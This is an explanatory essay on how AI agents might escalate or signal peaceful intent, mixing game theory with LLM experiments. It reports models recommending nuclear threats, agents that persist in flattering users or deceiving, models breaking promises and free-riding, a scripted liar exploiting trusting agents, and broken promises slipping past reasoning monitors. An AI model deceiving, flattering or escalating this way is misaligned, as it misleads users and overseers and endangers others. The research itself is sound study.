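*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) measured how stable such choices are. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers ran every version five times on each of eight models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers.

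A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation prompts. The rate ranged from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of these prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The model had the same information in every run, and only the order of the options and the randomness in its answers changed.

This kind of randomness is as dangerous to a rival as a software fault. If a booking agent block-books at random on one night in five, any rival with a cost below about 3 has reason to escalate.

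The models also made nuclear recommendations at different rates depending on which country they advised. The average rate was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States, in otherwise identical scenarios. Changing the name of the advised country gave the models no new information about its opponent. A well-informed adviser might still recommend different actions for different countries, because their nuclear doctrines differ. Some answers for China cited its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

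Jensen and colleagues also added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. Nuclear recommendations rose by 8.3 points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, and did not change significantly for the other five models. In the conflict game, a greater loss d lowers the belief threshold, so some increase would be reasonable. But the added text also introduced the idea of a nuclear strike, so the experiment cannot show whether fear or suggestion caused the increase. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

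Neither of these studies repeated Payne's simulations with newer models, and his results may not carry over. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the *GT-HarmBench* score rose from 44% to 59% in prisoner's dilemmas and fell from 55% to 31% in stag hunts.

If escalation is partly random or habitual, changing the agent's settings should reduce it without giving the agent any evidence about its rivals. Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested this in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, using an existing wargame and one small model, Mistral-7B. The model played eight nations over 14 simulated days, choosing among 27 kinds of action with escalation scores from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. They ran each version ten times.

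| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | – |
| Randomness setting halved, from 1 to 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Randomness setting cut to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to think about balancing aims and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |
| Short briefing on escalation and how adversaries may see one's actions | about 5.9 | 8% |

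The briefing was the only change that gave the model information about how rivals think, and it had the smallest effect. But it contained only general advice, with no evidence about a particular rival. The randomness setting contains no information, and part of its effect comes from the scale, on which a randomly chosen extreme action can add 60 points but a peaceful one subtracts at most 2.

Elbaum and Panter chose a small model with little safety training, so the percentages may not apply to larger models. For that model, much of the escalation had little to do with fear, and its operator could easily reduce it. A rival benefits less from such a fix because it cannot see the operator's settings and must still guess how the agent will behave.

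### Wrong beliefs or mere habit?

An agent that keeps escalating despite reassuring evidence may be choosing the best response under a wrong model of the world, rather than acting out of habit, according to *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026). The agent in the paper can represent only certain models. It adopts whichever fits its experience best and takes the best action under that model. That action determines what it experiences next, so a bad action can persist if the resulting experience keeps supporting the model that justified it.

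In one of their examples, users approve of 80% of honest answers and 60% of flattering ones, but the agent assumes that the two rates must add up to 100%. If it always flatters, it sees 60% approval and concludes that honesty would get only 40%. It then keeps flattering, and the continued 60% approval reinforces its mistake.

In another example, an agent gains 10 from honesty and 100 from successful deception, but loses 100 if it is caught deceiving. Deception is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below 45%. An agent that cannot imagine a chance above 10% keeps deceiving even if it is caught every time, because 10% is the closest estimate it can form. An agent that cannot imagine a chance below 90% stays honest even when there is no risk. If the range of possible estimates includes 45%, the agent may stay honest simply because it never tries deception to test its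 estimate, and a more optimistic belief would fit its experience equally well.

The argument also applies to the conflict game. Suppose an agent with c = 5 cannot put the chance of attack below 40%. Its threshold for escalating is 33%, so it escalates even against a rival that has refrained a thousand times. Verification would fail here because no evidence can bring the agent's belief below the threshold, even though its choice does follow from that belief. A penalty of 1.1 on escalation would work because it raises the threshold to just above 40%.

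Xu and colleagues tested the theory on six models: Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. In the deception game, system prompts gave each model an optimistic, pessimistic or mixed view of the risk of getting caught. Optimistic models deceived almost every time, even as the true risk approached 100%, and pessimistic models almost never did, even when it was zero. This matches the theory, but a model that followed its instructions and ignored the results would behave the same way.

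The flattery experiment produced a more distinctive result, with the models switching between the two kinds of answer most often when users usually disapproved of both. The theory predicts this, because each failure makes the other answer look better. A simple rule of changing answers after a failure would also cause switching, though a fixed habit of flattery would not. Neither experiment involved a second strategic agent, so the application to escalation remains theoretical.

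Changing the payoffs while keeping the agent's belief constant would separate belief from habit more clearly. An agent that puts the chance of attack at 45% should escalate if its cost is 5, where the threshold is 33%, and refrain if its cost is 9, where the threshold is 60%. An agent acting out of habit would act the same way in both cases. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) proposes a related check, in which a model states its belief and is scored on whether its action is a best response to that belief. If the model names several possibilities, the score weights them by the likelihoods it expressed. A model could still pass by inventing a belief to justify an action it had already chosen.

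Researchers can get around this by estimating beliefs from inside the model. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) tracked a model's beliefs about its opponent as it reasoned through repeated games. In most of the games, these beliefs correlated with the model's final action. Against an opponent that copied its previous move, the model had misidentified the opponent by the end of almost half the rounds. When it identified the opponent correctly, it learned to cooperate.

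*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found a weaker link between belief and action. Across 1,000 repeated games, a model's chance of choosing the best response to its own internal belief depended on whether that action was labelled A or B. Writing the belief into the prompt partly corrected this bias. Operators who want an agent to act on reassuring evidence may therefore need to make it state its estimate of the rival before choosing, as Payne's models had to.

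## Can agents avoid escalation by talking first?

Before tonight's decision, each booking agent could send the other a message such as "I will book day by day". This would be cheap talk, meaning that sending the message has no direct effect on either agent's payoff, doesn't bind the sender, and can't be checked by the other agent. In the standard example, 99% of agents would rather have peace, so it may seem enough for them to say so.

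Talking first may not prevent escalation, for a reason the economist Robert Aumann explained in 1990. Baliga and Sjöström apply his argument to the conflict game, where every agent wants its rival to refrain from attacking, whatever the agent itself plans to do. The rival's restraint saves a peaceful agent a loss of 15 and gives an attacker an extra 0.1. If some message made restraint more likely, all agents would therefore send it, including the dominant hawks. The rival would learn nothing from it, and the fear spiral would continue as before.

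Agents couldn't avoid escalation by labelling themselves honestly either. Suppose agents with a low cost of escalating say "Hawk" and the rest say "Dove". An agent that hears "Hawk" escalates in self-defence, so the low-cost agents would do better to say "Dove" too. Baliga and Sjöström proved that if messages split the population at a single cost in this way, every agent escalates whatever was said.

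### Why some agents would say "Hawk"

Baliga and Sjöström's answer to Aumann is that agents also want to know what their rivals will do. A dominant hawk has no use for this information because it will escalate anyway. An agent that would lose a lot by escalating mostly wants its rival to hold back. The agents in between care most about matching their rival's choice, and some of them will accept a higher risk of conflict to be certain what that choice will be.

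Both sides speak at the same time and then choose their actions. In the resulting equilibrium, two cost cutoffs, cL and cH, divide the agents into three groups. Agents with costs below cL, including all the dominant hawks, are very tough. Agents between the cutoffs are fairly tough, and agents above cH are peaceable. The fairly tough agents say "Hawk" and everyone else says "Dove".

| Messages | Possible senders | Actions |
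|---|---|---|
| Hawk and Hawk | Two fairly tough agents | Both refrain |
| Hawk and Dove | A fairly tough agent, and one that is very tough or peaceable | Both escalate |
| Dove and Dove | Two agents, each very tough or peaceable | Very tough agents escalate, peaceable agents refrain |

If both agents say "Hawk", they can safely make peace, because a dominant hawk would never have said it. If one says "Hawk" and the other says "Dove", each escalates because it expects the other to, and with no dominant doves in the population this expectation is correct. An agent that says "Hawk" therefore always knows what its rival will do next. Saying "Dove" gives an agent the best chance that its rival will refrain from escalating, but if the rival also says "Dove", the agent has to guess whether the rival is peaceable or very tough.

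### The cutoffs in the standard example

An agent with a cost of exactly cL must do equally well by saying "Hawk" and by saying "Dove" and then attacking. "Hawk" saves it the cost of escalating whenever the rival is fairly tough too. "Dove" gains it μ whenever the rival is peaceable. With F(c) again standing for the share of agents whose cost is below c, the two are equal when

[F(cH) − F(cL)] cL = [1 − F(cH)] μ.

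An agent with a cost of exactly cH must do equally well by saying "Hawk" and by saying "Dove" and refraining if it hears "Dove" back. "Hawk" costs it cH unless the rival also says "Hawk". "Dove" costs it cH if the rival says "Hawk" and d if the rival is very tough. The two are equal when

[1 − 2(F(cH) − F(cL))] cH = F(cL) d.

With μ = 0.1, d = 15 and costs spread evenly from 0 to 10, the solution is cL ≈ 1.02 and cH ≈ 1.82. This makes about 10% of agents very tough, 8% fairly tough and 82% peaceable. The table shows what an agent in each group can expect from each of its options.

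| Cost c | Say "Hawk" | Say "Dove", then escalate | Say "Dove", refrain if the rival does too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (very tough) | −0.46 | **−0.42** | −1.57 |
| 1.4 (fairly tough) | **−1.29** | −1.32 | −1.64 |
| 5 (peaceable) | −4.60 | −4.92 | **−1.93** |

The fairly tough agents stop the fear spiral by identifying themselves. When both sides say "Dove", the chance that the other side is very tough is 11.1%. The most easily frightened of the peaceable agents, with a cost just above 1.82, escalates only if it puts the chance of attack above 11.6%, so it does not escalate. Without messages, it would have to allow for attacks by everyone with a cost below 1.82, who make up 18% of agents. It would then escalate, which would make other agents more afraid.

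With talk, two randomly chosen agents keep the peace with a probability of about 67.5%, compared with zero without it. Nearly all of this comes from pairs of peaceable agents, while pairs in which both agents say "Hawk" contribute only 0.6 percentage points. In another 16.7% of pairs, a very tough agent attacks a peaceable one that trusted its "Dove" message. Both sides escalate in the remaining 15.8%. Every type still does better with talk than without it. For example, an agent with c = 5 loses 1.93 on average instead of 5.

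Baliga and Sjöström point out that any cheap talk that makes peace possible must also let dominant hawks sometimes attack unsuspecting rivals, because no hawk would choose to reveal itself. Their historical example is Hitler, who agreed in 1935 to limit his fleet to 35% of the size of Britain's but had no intention of respecting the treaties he signed.

When agents can talk, it also matters how rare hawks are. In the silent game, every agent still escalates when μ is cut to 0.001, but with talk the same cut lowers the cutoffs to about 0.14 and 0.21 and raises the probability of peace to about 96%.

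All this depends on both agents using the words in the same way. The two equations have a second solution, with cutoffs of about 0.10 and 4.95, in which nearly half of all agents say "Hawk" and the probability of peace is only 49%. In a third equilibrium, everyone ignores the messages and escalates. The best of the three also uses English oddly, since two agents that both say "Hawk" go on to make peace. Agents that learned language from ordinary text might not reach it.

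### Where talk stops working

The arrangement fails if hawks are common, because a larger share of the agents that say "Dove" are then very tough. In the standard example, raising μ to 0.55 lowers the probability of peace to about 44%. Once μ exceeds about 0.56, the point at which dominant hawks make up 5.6% of agents, no pair of cutoffs solves both equations, so this equilibrium no longer exists. If the players are known to be in a prisoner's dilemma, talk is useless.

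Baliga and Sjöström note that talk is also the wrong remedy for the false alarms in Schelling's model. An agent that doesn't know it has a software fault will promise restraint in good faith.

A less obvious obstacle is slight uncertainty about the situation both sides are in. Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, study two sides that aren't certain whether they are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both booking agents know that they each have c = 5, but the gain from block-booking, μ, is 0.1 in a calm market and 9 in a tight one. In a tight market, block-booking is the better choice whatever the rival does. A market score above zero means the market is calm. One agent sees the exact score, and the other's reading is off by up to one point in either direction.

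If the score is 50, both agents escalate even though each is certain that the market is calm and that the other is certain of it too. An agent whose reading is below −1 knows that the market is tight, so it escalates. Even in a calm market, an agent with c = 5 refrains only if it thinks its rival is at least 67% likely to refrain. An agent with a reading of −0.7 sees a 35% chance that its rival's reading is below −1, so it thinks its rival is at most 65% likely to refrain, and it escalates. So does any agent with a reading below about −0.66. Once agents expect that, those with readings below −0.32 escalate, then those below 0.03, and so on in steps of about a third of a point. After about 150 steps, the same reasoning applies to an agent with a reading of 50.

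Few real agents would follow the argument that far, and Acharya and Ramsay treat the long chain of beliefs as a metaphor for the deep suspicions of national leaders. They also asked whether talk could break the chain, and their answers are discouraging. Each agent wants the other to refrain, so each has a reason to exaggerate how calm the market looks. If only one agent can talk, no finite list of messages produces any restraint. In this example, that result applies to agents with costs up to about 7.5. They also proved that if each agent can choose between two messages, talk fails only when agents gain little from refraining together instead of attacking a peaceful rival, which here means costs below about 1.96. Whether a longer exchange would help two agents with c = 5 is an open question.

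Baliga and Sjöström reach a more hopeful result because their agents have different costs, and so weigh certainty against restraint differently and choose different messages. In the market example, the agents have identical payoffs and differ only in how they read a shared fact, so they would all choose the same message. Publishing a market forecast to both at once would help more than any promise, because neither would have to wonder what the other had read.

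### One-word messages between language models

In at least one game, language models cooperated far more when they could talk first. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3 play three rounds of a stag hunt. If all four hunted the stag, each got 10 points. If anyone hunted hares, the hare hunters got 3 each and the stag hunters got nothing. Without messages, the models cooperated 0% of the time. When each could first broadcast a single word to the group, they cooperated 96.7% of the time. In groups made up of two pairs from the same model families, cooperation rose from 52.2% to 100%.

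The word was usually "stag", which made up 73% of messages in cooperative rounds. Vaguer words such as "together" worked less well. Hunting the stag is the better choice if there is at least a 30% chance that all the others will do so, and four announcements of "stag" could easily raise a model's estimate above that. The instructions may also have contributed to the increase, because only the models that could talk were told to send a message that would help them coordinate.

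Aumann's objection does not apply to this game. A hare hunter gets 3 points whatever the others do, so it gains nothing by luring them into hunting the stag. The experiment therefore shows that these models can coordinate through talk when they have no reason to lie. In the conflict game, an attacker does have a reason to lie, because it gains from its rival's restraint.

Madmoun and Lahlou also tested talk in a game where players could gain by lying. In this public goods game, four players decided how much of their money to put into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Players could then pay to punish one another. A contributor got back only 0.4 of each token it put in, so a selfish player would prefer to keep its own tokens while the others contributed. Talk raised contributions from 48% to 71% but cut average payoffs from 184 to 128. According to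 the paper, agents that signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment.

With a multiplier of 4, each token returned a full token to its contributor, so contributing did not reduce the contributor's own payoff. In this version, talk raised contributions from 55% to 100% and payoffs slightly, from 458 to 480, and three OpenAI models, including the reasoning model o1-preview, went from 0% to 100% cooperation. *GT-HarmBench* likewise found that the effect of talk depends on the game, and that messages made crashes more common in chicken.

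### One liar, and some hidden messages

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) added a liar to the same stag hunt. Computer scientists call a component Byzantine if it may send misleading messages instead of just failing. The Byzantine agent was a short script that always sent the message "stag" but hunted hares. The groups played five-round games, 20 in each condition.

Without a liar, all four agents hunted the stag in 77% of rounds. With a liar, they never did, but the rules guaranteed that result because success required all four. Among the other three agents, 98% hunted the stag in the first round, but only 43% did in the second, after seeing the betrayal, and 38% did in the fifth.

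Switching to hares was clearly the best response to a partner that had broken its word. Mixtral and DeepSeek nearly always gave up on the stag for good after a betrayal. Qwen and Llama usually kept trying, and earned 0.45 points a round against 2.42 for the models that switched. After four failed rounds, Qwen reasoned that the repeated friendly words might be a sign of growing trust. A model that trusts words so much more than actions is easy to exploit. A liar that broke its word only half the time did less damage, but group success still fell to 12%.

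El Mir and colleagues then removed the liar and hid some messages. In a ring, each agent could see messages from only two others. In a star, one central agent saw every message, and the rest saw only the central agent's messages.

| Messages visible | Group success, agents told | Group success, agents not told |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70% | 100% |
| Ring | 5% | 100% |
| Star | 0% | 80% |

Losing the messages therefore did little harm by itself. The researchers suggest that agents who knew messages were missing began to worry about the players they couldn't hear from. This worry could also grow, because each agent knew that the others were missing messages too, and so had reason to expect caution from them and to be cautious in return.

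The comparison overstates the effect of disclosure, because the two sets of instructions differed in other ways. The informed agents received an extra prompt to consider what unseen players might have said, which ended with the question "Is it safe to cooperate?" The instructions for the uninformed agents left out the number of players, and these agents never saw what the hidden players had done in earlier rounds. The wording clearly mattered, since the uninformed groups did better even when nothing was hidden. But these differences are unlikely to explain the whole drop from 70% to 5% among the informed agents.

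### Do models keep their promises?

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* that nine models broke their public promises in 56.6% of cases, with rates ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. These figures are some evidence against relying on talk, but two features of the study limit what they imply about stag hunts.

First, the researchers assigned the models their promises. They went through every possible combination of announcements, told the model which one it had supposedly made, and asked what it would do. This gave all the models the same opportunities to deviate, but it included announcements that no sensible agent would make. An agent that chooses its own announcements may treat them as more binding or choose ones it can keep, although Payne's models often went beyond signals they had chosen themselves.

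Second, the average combines six games in which breaking a promise means different things. Weakest Link is the closest to a stag hunt. Each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and receives three times the lowest effort in the group, minus twice its own. The best choice is always to match the lowest effort among the others. Suppose the researchers have assigned an agent the announcement "5" and another player has announced "1". The agent loses 7 if it keeps its promise, but it gains 1 if it drops to 1, and nobody else is worse off.

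Weakest Link has six effort levels, so a model's assigned announcement differs from the others' lowest announcement in 30 of 36 combinations, or 83%. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash broke their promises in exactly 83% of cases, doing so whenever they could gain by matching the others and keeping their word when the announcements already matched. These broken promises are counted as lying in the study, but in this game they amount to perfect coordination. Eight of the nine models never broke a promise in Weakest Link in a way that helped them and hurt the group.

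GPT-5 also broke 83% of its promises in the study's public goods game, but there it was free-riding. It broke every promise to contribute, because keeping money always paid more than giving it. Across all the games, models took 73% of the opportunities to gain without harming the group and 38% of those to gain at its expense.

The pattern fits agents that choose the best response to what others have announced and give little weight to their own promises. In a conflict between two coordination types, such an agent would keep a promise to refrain if its rival promised the same. It would break the promise if it were a dominant hawk. Because it takes announcements at face value, it would be vulnerable to a hawk that said "Dove".

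Shi and colleagues had another model rate the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises and found that most of it showed little or no awareness that a promise was being broken. This is weak evidence about what the models noticed, because the prompt asked for only brief reasoning and the models hadn't made the promises themselves. But it suggests that an operator who looks for dishonest reasoning in an agent's written explanations will miss many broken promises.

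None of these experiments gave agents private costs like those in the conflict game, so nobody has tested whether language models would find the equilibrium in which agents with middling costs say "Hawk".

### Do reasons help?

An agent could also explain why it intends to refrain. The booking agent might write that its budget doesn't cover a season's vans, so block-booking would cost it dearly. If its rival could be sure of this, the fear spiral would never start, because one agent's cost would be common knowledge. But a dominant hawk can write the same explanation, so it is still cheap talk unless the rival can check it.

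In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) tested reasons that a recipient could partly check. One copy of GPT-4.1 acted as a trader proposing deals and another as a risk manager. The trader could attach a short explanation and structured claims, such as whether it was hedging or speculating and whether the risk was within the agreed limit. The system checked some of these claims against the truth in a random share of cases. For deals within the rules but close to the limits, approval rose from 9% or less without claims to more than 96% with them.

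Much of this increase follows from the rules of the experiment. The system rejected deals with missing claims unless they were clearly safe, so a trader that left them out had little chance of approval. Bańka and Chudziak also didn't test a trader that gave its reasons only in free text, so the results can't separate the value of giving an explanation from the value of filling in the required fields.

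The trader, GPT-4.1, seems to have been mostly honest for reasons other than the checks. Suppose a lie gains V if it succeeds and loses L if the checks expose it. Ignoring the small cost of writing, lying is profitable until the chance of detection reaches V/(V + L). That threshold is 33% when V = 1 and L = 2, and 67% when V = 2 and L = 1. The system checked only 30% of deals in these tests, so lying should have been profitable in both cases. Yet at most 0.4% of approved deals broke the rules, and the rate stayed below 1% even when the system checked nothing. A more ruthless trader might have entered false information in the same fields.

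### Private reassurance in a long conflict

Agents that meet repeatedly can also use messages to respond to what has already gone wrong. In *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, each agent serves for two seasons, and every encounter pairs an agent in its second season with one in its first. The older agent remembers only whether its previous opponent seemed hostile, and may have misread it. Before both sides act, the older agent can privately reassure the newcomer, though doing so lowers its own payoff.

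A normal agent doesn't send a reassurance after a peaceful first season. After a hostile one, it expects trouble and is tempted to strike first, but it sometimes sends a reassurance instead. Aggressors send the same message just often enough to leave the newcomer undecided about whether to trust it. With c = 5, this happens when the newcomer thinks there is a 67% chance that the sender will refrain from striking. The newcomer therefore trusts only some reassurances, and those prevent conflicts that would otherwise have begun.

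Private reassurance makes conflicts between normal agents rarer but no shorter. In this model, fighting ends only when an agent mistakes an attack for restraint. If such misreadings occur once in 200 encounters, a conflict lasts 200 encounters on average, with or without reassurance.

This result depends on how much an agent must sacrifice to send the message. If the sacrifice is too large, nobody sends the message. If it is too small, aggressors copy the message so freely that it is no longer convincing, and a message that requires no sacrifice carries no information at all in the basic model. The paper finds that even a tiny difference between what normal agents and aggressors must sacrifice makes the message partly informative again.

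## When is a signal costly enough to be believed?

A reassurance is informative only if aggressors send it less often than peaceful agents do. Charging for the message can achieve this if peaceful agents find being trusted worth the price and aggressors don't. Economists call this separation, because an agent's decision to pay then reveals which kind it is.

Suppose each booking agent can pay a fee to charity before tonight's decision, and each then sees whether the other has paid. If both paid, both refrain. Otherwise both escalate, as they would without a signal.

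### How the temptation to attack sets the price

To a coordination type, the other side's trust is worth c, because it replaces mutual escalation with peace. A dominant hawk escalates whatever happens, so trust doesn't save it c. It gains only an unprepared victim, which is worth μ. Either benefit arises only if the other agent has paid as well. If a share q of agents pay, a fee of s keeps hawks away when

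s ≥ qμ,

and a coordination type finds the fee worthwhile when

c ≥ s/q.

Let x be the cost at which an agent is just willing to pay. With costs spread evenly from 0 to 10, q is 1 − x/10, so the fee that produces the cutoff x is

s = x(1 − x/10).

In the standard example, a fee of 0.2 puts the cutoff cost at about 0.204, and the 98% of agents above it pay. A hawk would gain 0.098 on average from being trusted, which is less than the fee, so it doesn't pay. About 1% of agents have costs between 0.1 and 0.204. They would like peace, but the fee is too high for them. The chance that both agents pay and keep the peace is about 96%, compared with 67.5% when they can only talk. An agent with c = 5 loses about 0.30 on average, including the fee, instead of 1.93.

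The fee could be as low as 0.099. Below that, hawks would pay it and attack.

If μ rises to 4, 40% of agents are dominant hawks. Keeping them all out requires a cutoff of at least 4. If most agents are to pay, the fee must then be at least 2.4, at which 60% pay and the probability of peace is 36%. No fee makes peace more likely than that. Above 2.4, fewer peaceable agents pay, and above 2.5 no one does, because too few others would pay to make it worthwhile. Lower fees can keep hawks out only if fewer than 40% of agents pay, which makes peace even less likely.

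Under these conditions, the required fee depends on the temptation to exploit trust, not on the damage from an attack, d. Fees can also work where talk fails. At μ = 0.56, a fee of 0.53 gives an 89% chance of peace. But agents that expect nobody else to pay won't pay either, so they still need a shared understanding of what the payment means.

A signal can still help when its cost is too low to separate the types completely. In his lecture notes *National Security Strategy* (2014), Slantchev gives an example with threats instead of reassurances. A challenger gains 10 if the defender gives in. A weak challenger never bluffs if escalating costs it 11, but sometimes bluffs if escalating costs 7. At a cost of 7, the defender needs to resist only 15% of challenges to limit bluffing, compared with 50% when escalating costs nothing, so fewer challenges end in war.

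### Restraint as a signal

Restraint can itself be a costly signal, so agents can send one without giving money to a charity. In *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, Kydd shows that a state can signal benign intentions by not building arms. The risk of a concession has to be moderate. A concession with no military value is cheap talk, while a very dangerous one is too risky even for an honest state. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) concludes that reassurance can work if trustworthy players are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

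His model has two rounds, and the stakes in the first are α times those in the second. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested it in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* with the following second-round payoffs.

| Outcome for the player | Benign player | Hostile player |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | $1.00 | $0.67 |
| Player defects, other cooperates | $0.67 | $1.00 |
| Both defect | $0.33 | $0.33 |
| Player cooperates, other defects | $0 | $0 |

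Let t be the initial probability that the other player is benign. A hostile player that cooperates in round one to win trust gives up a third of α, whatever the other player does. In round two it can then exploit a benign partner, which is worth two-thirds of a dollar with probability t. Pretending therefore doesn't pay if α is at least 2t. A benign player also gains two-thirds of a dollar with probability t by earning trust, but in round one it gains a third of α if its partner cooperates and loses the same amount if its partner defects. Working this through, separation requires

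2t ≤ α ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t)

when t is below one half. Above that, there is no upper limit.

At t = 1/3, the stakes of the first round must be between two-thirds and twice those of the second. The booking agents might share vans on a few routes for a week before they share the regional pool. Kydd correctly stresses that suitable stakes exist however little the players trust each other, but the range becomes very narrow as trust falls. The ratio of first-round to second-round stakes must be between 0.20 and 0.25 when t is 10%, and between 0.0200 and 0.0204 when t is 1%. Two very suspicious agents would have to know each other's level of trust almost exactly to find suitable stakes.

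Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all of them students, play the game at three levels of trust and six levels of stakes. Benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves when first-round stakes were a fifth of second-round stakes, but nearly 85% when first-round stakes were double. Cooperation between benign pairs in round two peaked at middling stakes, as Kydd's theory predicts. But it was much less common than predicted, and low initial trust did lasting harm. When initial trust was low (t = 1/3), benign pairs failed to cooperate 60% to 80% of the time even at middling stakes. Players understood the signal but either gave it too little weight or were afraid to send it.

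### Four ways to pay

The fee to charity is only one way to make a signal costly. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) sorts costs into four categories, based on when the sender incurs them and whether they depend on what the sender does later. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the same categories to AI policy in *Decoding Intentions* (2023).

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | CSET's example | For a booking agent |
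|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Large investments in facilities for testing AI | A fee to charity |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Continuing to account for the use of AI chips | A monthly fee for an outside monitor |
| Tied hands | Later, only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models | A penalty clause for block-booking |
| Reducible | Now, but it can recover some of the cost | Investment in AI models that are easier to interpret | A deposit refunded after a season of daily bookings |

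In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of cost made a signal more credible when they were large, but only reducible costs did so when they were small. The experiments involved people, so they don't show how a language model would weigh these costs.

Sunk costs can reveal what an agent wants, but they don't change what it will do next. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could reassure rivals who fear that it will use advanced AI to destroy them. It argues that burning resources would not reassure them, because an aggressive state has even more to gain from trust than a restrained one. Trust protects the aggressive state from a preventive attack now, and it can still dominate its rivals later.

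This conclusion differs from the result for the booking agents because of timing. A hawk that attacks tonight loses c with or without trust, so trust is worth only μ to it. Suppose instead that trust lets the hawk avoid tonight's conflict and attack later without loss. Trust is then worth c + μ to the hawk and only c to a peaceable agent with the same c, so no fee can deter the hawk without also deterring the peaceable agent.

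A deposit can prevent escalation even when it reveals nothing about motives. Suppose each agent deposits an amount D with a third party and forfeits its deposit if it escalates for any reason. This raises each agent's cost of escalating from c to c + D. With μ = 4, a deposit of 4 leaves no dominant hawks. Would-be hawks also have reason to pay, since refusing would lead to mutual escalation. Because everyone pays, the deposit doesn't show which agents would have been hawks, but nobody gains by attacking a peaceful rival. Agents that don't escalate get their money back and lose only the use of it in the meantime.

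A deposit of 4 still leaves mutual escalation as a second equilibrium, but a deposit above 5 removes it. The agents with the highest costs would then lose more than 15 by escalating, so they become dominant doves, which refrain whatever they expect others to do. Their restraint reassures agents with slightly lower costs, and the fear spiral runs in reverse until everyone refrains.

This assumes that the third party can tell who escalated and can keep the money. Patell and Guest add that an aggressor may wait until it gets its deposit back, or become powerful enough to seize the deposit or do without it. They suggest that a state could house AI chips as a deposit in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The state would never need to take the chips back, and the host could confiscate or destroy them if the state broke its word.

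### Giving up a means of attack

An agent can also give up the ability to escalate. If agent A permanently gives up its permission to block-book, and B can confirm this, B no longer has to fear escalation by A. B therefore also refrains from escalating, unless it is a dominant hawk. B doesn't need to judge A's motives, as it would if A had burned money instead.

But A can no longer defend itself. In the standard example, it faces a 1% chance of losing 15, an expected loss of 0.15. That is better than certain mutual escalation for the 98.5% of agents whose costs are above 0.15. With μ = 4, the expected loss is 6, and only 40% of agents would accept it. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) identifies this vulnerability as a general reason why peaceful intentions are harder to signal than resolve. A leader who truly means to fight loses nothing by publicly vowing not to back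 down, whereas most well-known gestures of reassurance make even an honest sender more vulnerable.

The two agents can avoid this exposure by letting both permissions lapse at the same moment. Patell and Guest discuss another possibility, weapons that work only in response to an attack. A booking platform could similarly unlock an agent's block-booking permission only after its rival had made a block booking. This rule would protect A only if some vans were still available by then and neither agent could fake or hide a block booking.

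### What can cost an AI agent anything?

*The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that nobody can shame, imprison or meaningfully fine an AI agent. If so, a fee might not be a real cost to the agent that pays it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, provide some evidence for this. They had seven language models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different groups of people, and found consistent preferences. They then told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay, translation or other writing won a competition. Judges preferred the work done for a favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. A direct appeal for effort produced the better work 76.8% of the time.

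The experiment tested whether rewards make models try harder, whereas sending a costly signal means choosing between options. The models made choices consistently, so a fee could still affect an agent's decision even if a bonus wouldn't improve its writing. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) cites work by Kirshner and colleagues in which models preferred enforceable contracts to arrangements based on trust. But the cost has to change an agent's options or payoffs. In 240 runs described in *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), motivational text that changed neither had no measurable effect on what the agents did.

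Some costs make a signal believable even if the agent doesn't care about losing anything, because they limit what it can do. For example, an agent may lack permission to block-book, have a visible spending cap, or have too little computing power to run the copies an attack would need. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that agents get their principal's approval before irreversible or high-value transactions. A rival that could see this rule in force would know that the agent couldn't escalate overnight by itself. Agents can also put up something they need for their work as collateral. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes bonds of processor time or model-usage credits, which an agent would forfeit for breaking a contract, but it leaves the detailed design to later work.

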